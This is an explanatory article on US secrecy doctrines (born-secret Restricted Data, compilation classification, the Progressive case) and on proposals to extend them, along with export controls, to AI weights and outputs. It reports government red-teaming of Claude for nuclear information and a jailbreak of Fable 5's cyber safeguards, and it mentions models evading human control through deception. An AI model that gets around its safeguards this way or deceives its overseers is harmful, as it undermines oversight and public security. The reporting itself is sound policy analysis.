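# Proposals to extend secrecy and compilation rules to AI models and their outputs

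## How United States law makes privately created or already public information secret

Secrecy law in the United States deals mostly with the government's own information. An official decides that a document or fact needs protection and marks it, and the people who hold it must keep it from anyone without clearance. Two doctrines go further. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some nuclear information is secret even if a private person worked it out alone and no official has seen it. Under the general rules on classified information, officials can classify a collection of public facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. Lawyers and officials have asked whether either doctrine could govern AI models, because developers train them on huge amounts of public material and their answers can combine it in new ways.

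A secrecy rule for AI models would primarily control a file containing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, while developers of closed-weight models keep them private and usually offer only the model's answers over the internet. A rule could therefore target either the weights or the answers. The secrecy and compilation doctrines are much older than this technology, though, and their most famous test concerned a magazine article.

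### Ordinary classification and Restricted Data

Most classified information has that status under a presidential order. The current one is Executive Order 13526, whose text stands on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. Section 1.1 sets four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The United States government owns the information, produced or commissioned it, or controls it.
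3. The information falls into one of eight listed categories, such as intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction, or scientific matters relating to national security.
4. The official reasonably expects an unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The ownership condition alone excludes the work of a physicist who does research at home with her own money, however alarming her results. If an official has significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official must also leave the information unclassified.

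Restricted Data is secret by default. Congress created the category in 1946, and in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defined it as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (in essence plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. It does not require an official to classify the data, the government to own it, or anyone to estimate the damage from disclosure. Lawyers therefore read "all data" as "born secret", meaning that data concerning any of the three subjects is Restricted Data from the moment someone originates it.

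Arvin Quist, who was a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, argues in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the government can declassify Restricted Data but has no power to make information Restricted Data. A private researcher without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess her own work. The Act does not forbid her to generate it, only to pass it to unauthorised people.

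The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. According to Quist, the line between the two proved hard to draw. In early 1946, news emerged of Soviet espionage aimed at atomic information, along with worries that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak. The final law covered nearly all information in the field, on the assumption that a new discovery might matter so much that it had to be controlled immediately, without waiting for an official to decide.

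The Department of Energy, which now administers the category, has softened this in practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an initial determination. The director must consider, among other things, whether the information is already so widely known among knowledgeable people that keeping it secret would make the classification programme less credible. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide to classify information that private persons generate outside any government contract. They must do so personally and in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. Quist dates the first such decision to 26 June 2001, when the Secretary found that private work on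 SILEX, a laser method for separating isotopes, was Restricted Data.

The idea that private information is born secret is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Secretary's signature makes it secret, because signing something already secret would only record its status. Quist saw a similar conflict in the department's 1998 rules, which barred officials from classifying information in cases of significant doubt. He wrote that there was "significant doubt" whether the Act gave them that discretion.

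The criminal offence is narrower than the definition of Restricted Data because it depends on the discloser's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section, someone who discloses such data intending to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that others will use the data for either purpose faces up to ten years, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. A person who finds a nuclear secret by accident and publishes it with no such intent or reason to believe commits neither offence.

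Before any crime occurs, the government can also ask a court under section 2280 of the same title for an injunction, an order forbidding the disclosure. District Judge Warren (1979) based his jurisdiction on that section in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

For three decades officials rarely needed to invoke the law, because people complied when asked. Quist recounts that in March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the responsible agency, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium at the commission's request.

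### Classification by compilation

The other doctrine covers compilations of individually unclassified items. Under section 1.7(e) of the White House order, officials may classify a compilation if the items together reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and is not already revealed by the individual items. The size of the compilation alone is not enough, and the ordinary conditions still apply, including government ownership or control.

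Compilation rules rest on the mosaic theory, which holds that harmless pieces of information can become sensitive when combined. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington compared foreign intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocuous bits.

The Defense Department has classified compilations of unclassified project titles because they revealed research trends. Suppose, for example, that a navy laboratory publishes the titles of its research projects, including one on bearings, one on rubber coatings and one on the flow of water past a propeller. No single title is revealing. But a reader who lists five years of titles by date finds two about quiet machinery in the first year and thirty in the last, and can guess where the navy is putting its effort.

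Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, thought it was a mistake to classify a list of unclassified titles because of the trend they reveal together. An adversary can collect the open titles and make the same list, he argued, so classifying the government's copy costs money, protects nothing, and makes the rest of the classification system less credible. In his view, if the trend deserves protection, officials should have classified enough of the titles to hide it in the first place. He based this on what classifiers call the keystone principle, that a secret cannot be divided into pieces that are all unclassified.

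Quist also makes a weaker, arithmetical argument that because releasing one unclassified item does zero damage by definition, releasing any number of them does zero damage in total. This assumes that damage simply adds up, which believers in the mosaic theory deny. For example, a safe's full combination is useful to a thief even though each digit alone is worthless.

Quist's objection applies only to what he calls true compilations, which a clerk could make, such as an alphabetical directory or a table of road distances. It does not apply where the compiler adds substance, for instance by using expert judgement to pick out the reliable facts. Nor does it apply to associations. A particular alloy may be unremarkable but become sensitive once someone connects it with a particular secret weapon, because the connection is a further fact that neither item contained. For Quist, the question about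 any supposed mosaic is therefore whether the combination created a new fact, or whether one of the pieces was secret from the start and somebody misjudged it.

The Energy Department's rules do not go as far as he would. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials can classify an association, where two or more unclassified facts "combined in a specific way" produce a classified statement. They can also classify a large number of similar items whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. Completeness is hard to judge. A later version of Quist's study, a book chapter also called *Classification of Compilations of Information*, gives a hypothetical in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, which raises the question of how to treat a list of 23, or of 499. In 2008, when the Navy told its classifiers to pay more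 attention to compilations, the Federation of American Scientists, a group that follows government secrecy, made a related complaint that the practice was open to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

The court cases in *Classification of Compilations of Information* differ on whether the government can withhold a compilation because it is more sensitive than its parts. A 1976 ruling made the Defense Department release the unclassified titles in its index of research reports, which in effect meant the whole index. In a 1982 case, a reporter sought readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. The trial judge ordered their release, noting that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The appeals court reversed, accepting the Army's argument that the collection was more sensitive than its parts, among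 other claims. In 1987 another appeals court also accepted this argument but sent the case back, partly to determine how many of the entries were already in a catalogue that any public library might hold.

All three disputes were about documents in the government's own files. A ruling that lets an agency withhold its list does not itself forbid the requester from compiling his own.

### United States v. The Progressive

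In 1979 the government tried to keep secret the information in "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article that the freelance writer Howard Morland had written for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. In a later talk, Morland (2005) described himself as "a nuclear weapons abolitionist". DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) write in *Born Secret* that a journalist culled the article's bomb design from unclassified materials. *At Last*, a Harvard Crimson editorial from that September, lists public libraries, scientific journals and an encyclopedia among the places where the information was available.

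The government sued, and on 9 March Warren issued a temporary order against publishing any Restricted Data in the article. In *‘Born Classified’*, a newspaper column from that month, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out that, unusually, the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. It only had to show that the article met the statutory definition and that the publishers had the required knowledge.

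The government argued in part that the article contained a core of information nobody had published before. Its lawyers also argued that national security allowed the government to censor public-domain information if someone had compiled it in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. According to Warren, they heavily emphasized "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

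The claim that the freelancer's manuscript was secret relied on both doctrines. Under the compilation doctrine, old facts could together make a new secret, but an ordinary executive order covers only government information and could not have applied to the manuscript. The Atomic Energy Act did apply, because its definition includes private work. The Act also created a criminal offence and let the government seek injunctions.

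The experts disagreed. Bethe, whose own article the commission had cut in 1950, swore in support of the government that the design concepts in the manuscript were not in the public literature. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder correspondence* that Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, became the star witness for the other side. The defence also had an argument from the statute. As Kirkus Reviews summarised it in a review of Morland's book, if everything came from public sources, he could hardly have had "reason to believe" that publishing it would injure the country.

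Judge Warren sided with the government. He found concepts in Morland's article that he could not find in the public realm, and held that the defendants had reason to believe that publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. He also thought the work of combining information mattered, because Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions or guess well. He compared Morland to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which very few of the people who could see the photograph could have done.

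That partly answers the objection Quist raised twelve years later. Morland did more than copy out public information, and under Quist's own scheme a compiler's expert selection can add something worth classifying. Warren did not believe that the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But only five countries had the weapon some twenty-six years after the first American test, and he worried that the article might help a medium-sized nation avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. An adversary could make the same compilation, but perhaps not soon.

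The strength of this answer depends on how much was already public. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own partisan account from November 1979, reports that the court record included more than twenty-five publications and broadcasts that had stated one or more of the three concepts the government wanted to protect. The government had not sought an injunction against any of them. If that count is right, the secret was largely the combination of the concepts, and there was fairly little to it.

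Warren acknowledged the heavy constitutional presumption against stopping publication in advance, but thought the danger great enough to overcome it. He was also impressed by a suggestion from the Federation of American Scientists that the two sides settle out of court. They did not settle, and Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction.

The injunction lasted until a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed an article containing Restricted Data about thermonuclear weapons, and the government dropped its suit as moot. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), on 1 October in an entry that gives no reasons. Morland's article ran unaltered in the November issue, six months late by his reckoning.

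No appellate court ever ruled on whether the government was right. Parker (2009), in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, maintains that the opinion still provides precedent for classification decisions. But a preliminary ruling by one trial judge binds no other court, so the opinion can only be persuasive. Quist, writing after 2001, knew of no other lawsuit brought to control Restricted Data after a private party refused to comply. In 2015, the physicist Kenneth Ford published *Building the H Bomb* over the Energy Department's objections, and the department did not try to stop him, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections*. The attention made the book a bestseller in its category.

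## Whether an AI model or its answers could be born secret or secret as a compilation

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI models. The two are researchers at Princeton University, and their argument has five steps:

1. The Act restricts nuclear weapons information no matter who produces it or how.
2. New combinations of public facts can count, as Judge Warren held when he stopped *The Progressive* from printing its article.
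3. A model trained on public material can produce such a combination.
4. An answer that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may therefore be Restricted Data, and giving it to a user may be unlawful.
5. If the public can retrieve that information from a model's published weights, the weights may be Restricted Data too, from the moment training encoded the information in them.

To show that the third step is realistic, they cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. They say the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. They expected the Act to become relevant as models approached the ability of a physics undergraduate, a level the best models have since passed.

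The first step is the best supported, because the definition of Restricted Data includes the words "all data". The second depends on Warren's ruling, which Zhang and Henderson acknowledge is not binding. Most of the new questions concern the last two steps.

Zhang and Henderson treat closed models more leniently than open-weight ones. A company that runs its own model can screen the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Filtering an open-weight model is extremely difficult, since anyone with the weights can run it without the filter.

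This distinction fits the criminal offence better than it fits the definition of Restricted Data. The Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, so a file of weights that qualifies on the day a company publishes it also qualified the day before. The filter only affects whether the company communicates the data to anyone. On Quist's reading of the Act, a closed developer would have no right to possess such a file, just as his private researcher has no right to possess her own work.

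They also think the Act may override some state laws. Under the doctrine of field preemption, states cannot regulate a subject that federal law already occupies, and the Act has no clause preserving state law on nuclear information. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have made developers liable in some circumstances for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The preemption argument could defeat only the nuclear and radiological parts of such a bill, because the Act does not deal with nerve agents or viruses.

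### Wrong answers and the developer's state of mind

The argument is easiest to accept for a complete and correct answer. But models also produce answers that are vague, partly right or confidently wrong. The phrase "all data concerning" does not require accuracy, so read literally it would cover a bomb design that could never work.

A court would probably look for some real danger before stopping anyone from publishing nonsense. But an incomplete answer could still be dangerous. Warren worried that Morland's article would help a country avoid failed approaches, and a model could do that without giving a full design. Someone has to judge which parts of the answer are right, and only people who know the secret can do so reliably. An official who tells a developer to remove one paragraph but keep another reveals something about both.

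The offence also depends on the discloser's intent or "reason to believe" that others will misuse the data. Zhang and Henderson read Warren as having more or less assumed that the publishers had reason to believe this once he found the information harmful. They argue that a court could do the same with a developer, especially one that had publicly warned of the danger. They quote an October 2024 statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it was "substantially closer" to real risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

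A developer's general warning that some of its system's answers may be dangerous falls well short of a reason to believe that someone will use particular nuclear data against the United States. The editors of *The Progressive* had a finished article and knew what was in it, while a developer has not seen the answers its system will give to millions of future questions. Treating the warning as sufficient would also make a company that tests its models and publishes the risks easier to prosecute than one that never tests, although Zhang and Henderson want more testing.

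If the government specifically warned a company that its model was giving out Restricted Data, and the company left the model unchanged, it could hardly claim that it didn't know.

### Whether weights contain information

The claim about open weights assumes that information can be "embedded" in them. Feldman explains why this is not straightforward in *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 article on the rules for American intelligence agencies. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to capture patterns in the data. The trained weights represent relationships within the data and are not a copy of it. Feldman argues that rules written for databases make no sense for a model, because they rely on an agency being able to find, tag and delete individual records, which a model does not have.

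He acknowledges that, as an exception, models sometimes memorise and repeat passages, particularly those that appear often in the training data or contain unusual patterns. He thinks developers can increasingly manage this with output filters, testing, and training methods that add noise to keep the model from learning identifiable details.

Feldman was writing about personal data, but his account raises a problem for Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that perhaps only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be secret. If nobody can isolate those weights, the government has to restrict the whole file or none of it.

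It does less damage to their main claim. The Act covers "data", and an object can reveal information without containing any text. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) gives a good example. In the 1960s a Michigan company made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles themselves were classified, apparently because a laboratory could have analysed them and learned how they responded to radar. By 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap. Destroying the waste tiles at various sites would have cost the Air Force around $650,000, and some of the molten metal would have stuck to the furnace and made the furnace classified too. The Air Force declassified the tiles instead.

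Weights could be secret in the same way, because of what someone can extract from them. They could also cause the same sort of problem, because developers copy weights between data centres, train them further for new purposes, and use one model's answers to train another. Officials would have to decide how far the secrecy extended.

Suppose a model has memorised no weapon design but is very good at physics, and a skilled user gets it to work one out over several days. The model and the user have derived the design rather than retrieved it, much as G. I. Taylor derived his result from a photograph. The design could be Restricted Data under the born-secret reading, but it does not follow that the weights were Restricted Data beforehand, any more than a physicist's education would be. Zhang and Henderson recognise the difficulty, and ask officials to evaluate autonomous scientific research systems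 separately from open models that may have nuclear information embedded in them.

### How an uncleared developer can know what is secret

A developer without security clearances cannot look up which nuclear facts are secret, so the practical solution so far has been to let the government test the model. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after nuclear weapons, began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed it was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings because of their sensitivity, so the public does not know whether either model produced anything secret.

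After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic turned the list into the classifier. The agency could not share its secrets and the company did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency then checked whether the labels were right.

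The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, so if the total was close to 300, only about eighty were benign. With no mistakes in eighty, the true rate of wrongly flagging benign prompts could be as high as 3 or 4%. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, but a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

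The list is useful for safety, but it does not determine what is legally secret, because it separates worrying conversations from harmless ones, and a worrying conversation might contain only declassified facts. A complete list of the secrets would itself be secret, so an uncleared company probably cannot get a much better one. Having the list may also increase the company's legal risk, because the company now has some idea of what the government considers dangerous.

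Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Zhang and Henderson point out that informal talks with the government may work for a few large companies but not for the many smaller ones that will reach the same capabilities later. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process that anyone can use.

They end by doubting whether secrecy is the right tool. If ordinary people have access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, they write, policy should perhaps focus on later stages. Phillips made a similar point with his bomb design, which he hoped would persuade the government to guard plutonium better.

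### Training data, weights and answers as compilations

The compilation doctrine applies differently to an AI model's training data, its weights and its answers, although it might seem to fit AI better than nuclear law does because a model is built from an enormous collection of mostly public text.

Training data is a compilation in the everyday sense. If a program has copied billions of public web pages, Quist's objection applies in full, because an adversary can run a similar program. The objection applies less fully to a smaller set in which experts have picked out the reliable papers on a sensitive subject, because their selection adds something that the individual papers lack.

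The compilation rule is harder to apply to model weights. Officials can classify a compilation only if it reveals a new relationship. Training captures relationships, but the original items are mostly gone from the weights, so an official could not lay them side by side and point to what they jointly reveal, as one can with a list of project titles. The official would have to prompt the model to output the relationship, and that output would already contain the secret.

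A model's answer is the closest match to the compilation doctrine because it is short, it can connect two facts that nobody has connected before, and an official can read it and describe the damage it would do. It is also the hardest to control, since a user can ask for parts of the connection in separate conversations or from different models and then combine them.

None of this matters in practice for most commercial models, because a private company's training data, weights and answers normally don't meet the ownership condition in Executive Order 13526.

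The legal position is different when an agency adapts a model for its own use. Feldman cites Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama that Scale AI trained further on military doctrine and other material for use on classified networks. If a navy laboratory trained a model on thousands of its own unclassified project reports, the government would control the resulting weights. Officials could then classify the weights if the model's answers revealed where the navy was concentrating its research.

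The intelligence agencies' privacy rules already make a similar distinction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance in November 2024 under which, according to Feldman, an agency that buys a commercial model does not "collect" the personal data used to train it. If the agency trains the model further on protected data, its usual rules on keeping, searching and sharing that data apply. Feldman objects that nobody can follow those rules for a set of weights, and that cautious agencies will give up building their own models. Classification would be simpler to apply in one respect, because officials can restrict access to a whole file without finding any particular record in it.

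### What a wider secrecy law would need

Biology, cyberattacks and cryptography fall outside the Atomic Energy Act's definition. A president could remove the ownership condition from the executive order, but an order mainly directs officials. It would not by itself create criminal liability for a private researcher who had never agreed to keep the government's secrets. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of how the government might restrict dangerous AI, treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research and argues that Congress must grant the authority.

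Congress would have to define the subject, choose an agency to administer the category, provide a way to release information from it, and decide what state of mind makes disclosure a crime. The definition would probably be the hardest part. Senator McMahon's drafters struggled to separate basic nuclear science from its applications, and the separation would be harder in biology. A law covering "all data concerning" dangerous viruses would cover vaccine research and much hospital work. In computer security, repairing a flaw takes much the same information as exploiting it.

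One existing law does apply to private ideas outside the nuclear field. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep a patent application secret if the head of a defence agency believes disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The House Committee on Government Operations found that the number of orders in force reached 6,149 at the end of 1958 and then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation, but the committee heard of only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders requested.

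Even so, the law applies only to people who seek a patent. A company that keeps its weights as a trade secret never has to apply for one, and neither does a mathematician who posts a proof online.

The committee's report also listed cryptography as one of three areas in which the government was trying to control private ideas. It noted that President Carter's 1978 executive order prevented officials from classifying most private research unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The order did not affect the Invention Secrecy Act. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs, but ultimately failed.

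### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Cryptography is now the hardest case. On 2 December 2026, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

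Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were not publishing their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the new federal standards designed to resist quantum computers and are unrelated to the papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had recently published openly.

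So the companies themselves withheld the results. Their statement mentions no statute or order requiring them to, but the administration had asked them to pause this kind of work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). That article said it was unclear whether all of the companies did. The next day, a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused at the NSA's request. One of the sources dated Anthropic's pause to October.

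Neither secrecy doctrine seems to give the NSA the power to insist. The weaknesses have nothing to do with nuclear energy, and private companies found them with their own models. The government can classify its own analysis of what the companies reported, but doing so does not obviously make the companies' original work secret. The episode resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's request to *Scientific American* in 1950, except that a statute backed the commission's request.

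The NSA was also considering firmer rules, which Reuters sources in Geo News said might require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit the help that commercial models give to users looking for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances could fill part of the legal gap, because people who accept one normally agree to protect classified information. But they would also exclude people, and one source said some foreign cryptographers might find their own work classified and be forbidden to see it.

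OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the work anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The joint statement gives his view some support. Two companies found weaknesses separately, though they have not disclosed whether they found the same ones, and they note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

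There is still a reasonable case for a short period of secrecy. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, an attack on encryption may need little more than the method and enough computing power, so early publication could do harm quickly. The potential harm shrinks as people replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, and delaying publication by even a few months could help others replace theirs. The Atomic Energy Act is a poor model because Restricted Data stays secret indefinitely unless the government acts to release it.

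## Reporting duties and export licences for AI models, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the federal government has mostly tried to control AI models through reporting duties and export rules, which don't require anyone to decide whether a model is secret. These measures differ in what triggers them, what they control, and what developers must do.

### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, mainly targeted "dual-use foundation models". The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines these as general-purpose models that are trained on broad data and have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights). They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.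 Examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

A developer can't easily apply that test before training, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed conditions, the reporting duties therefore depended on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. They applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26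 operations in less than twelve days.

The order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Developers did not need approval to train or release a model, and the order did not require them to keep anything secret. A company could submit its reports and then publish the weights.

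The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence. Critics objected that the Act was meant for shortages and supply chains, and did not authorise a standing system of safety reports from companies that might not sell anything to the government. The drafters seem to have anticipated this objection, since the order's stated purpose was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The Act does let the government collect much information from industry, which made a reporting duty easier to defend than a ban would have been.

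The order also asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, the department favoured monitoring the risks over restricting publication for the time being. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

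### The AI diffusion rule

A week earlier, the Commerce Department had gone further by adding model weights to its list of controlled items for the first time. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule, created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

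A technical note explains how to count them. For each piece of training data, running the model forward takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four more. A language model's training data consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

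Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13), or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, which is just over the 10^26 threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be just under it, at 9.6 × 10^25. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate for these models should count only the parameters in use. By the same formula, a model with ten billion parameters and 1.7 trillion training tokens would pass the earlier order's much lower biological threshold of 10^23.

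The note also covered models trained on the output of other models. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single AI model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it. A company therefore could not stay below the threshold by training a small model on the output of a large closed one.

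The rule exempted published weights and models derived from them with a modest amount of extra training. The bureau's reasons were that it knew of no open-weight model above 10^26, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that small companies and safety researchers benefited from having the weights. A developer could therefore post its weights online for anyone to download, including people in China, but needed a licence to send the same file, unpublished, to a customer in Brazil.

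The rule also exempted closed models no more capable than the best open-weight model, because there would be no reason to steal a model when one at least as good could be downloaded. The threshold would therefore rise with each major open release. If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match using the best published methods, closed models below that figure would be free of control. The open model did not have to be American, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened an American export control by publishing a capable enough model.

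Above the threshold, exporters needed a licence for every destination, but a licence exception covered most dealings with companies based in the United States and eighteen listed places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Those companies could hold the weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. For companies based elsewhere, officials would start from a presumption of denial. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the weights had to be stored on dedicated devices, and the holder had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those devices, so that a thief could not copy the weights.

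If a foreign company trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips made with American technology, the rule also put the weights under the EAR, wherever they went. But the bureau imposed no new limits on using a model over the internet, because it wanted foreigners to keep using American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was rescinding it. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it. That document states that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms that ECCN 4E091 was removed, although some of the provisions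 on chips survive.

### The letters to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or to release either model to a foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

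This was an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. A letter that cut off every foreign national was unprecedented.

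The letter cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which deals with military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That was an odd basis for a letter covering foreign nationals, since a Canadian student, for example, has no obvious connection with any of those countries. The letter also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes an export-control expert who said the department had never used that power before.

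Four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the department had gone through the public notice and interagency process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one. His statement explains the usual procedure for letters, but it does not obviously answer the members' question about a separate step in the statute.

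The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon work. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

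Outsiders can't easily judge between these accounts, because the government did not publish its evidence. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter. But Anthropic conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. The dispute was therefore partly about how much risk is acceptable in a product on general sale, and no rule set a standard for that.

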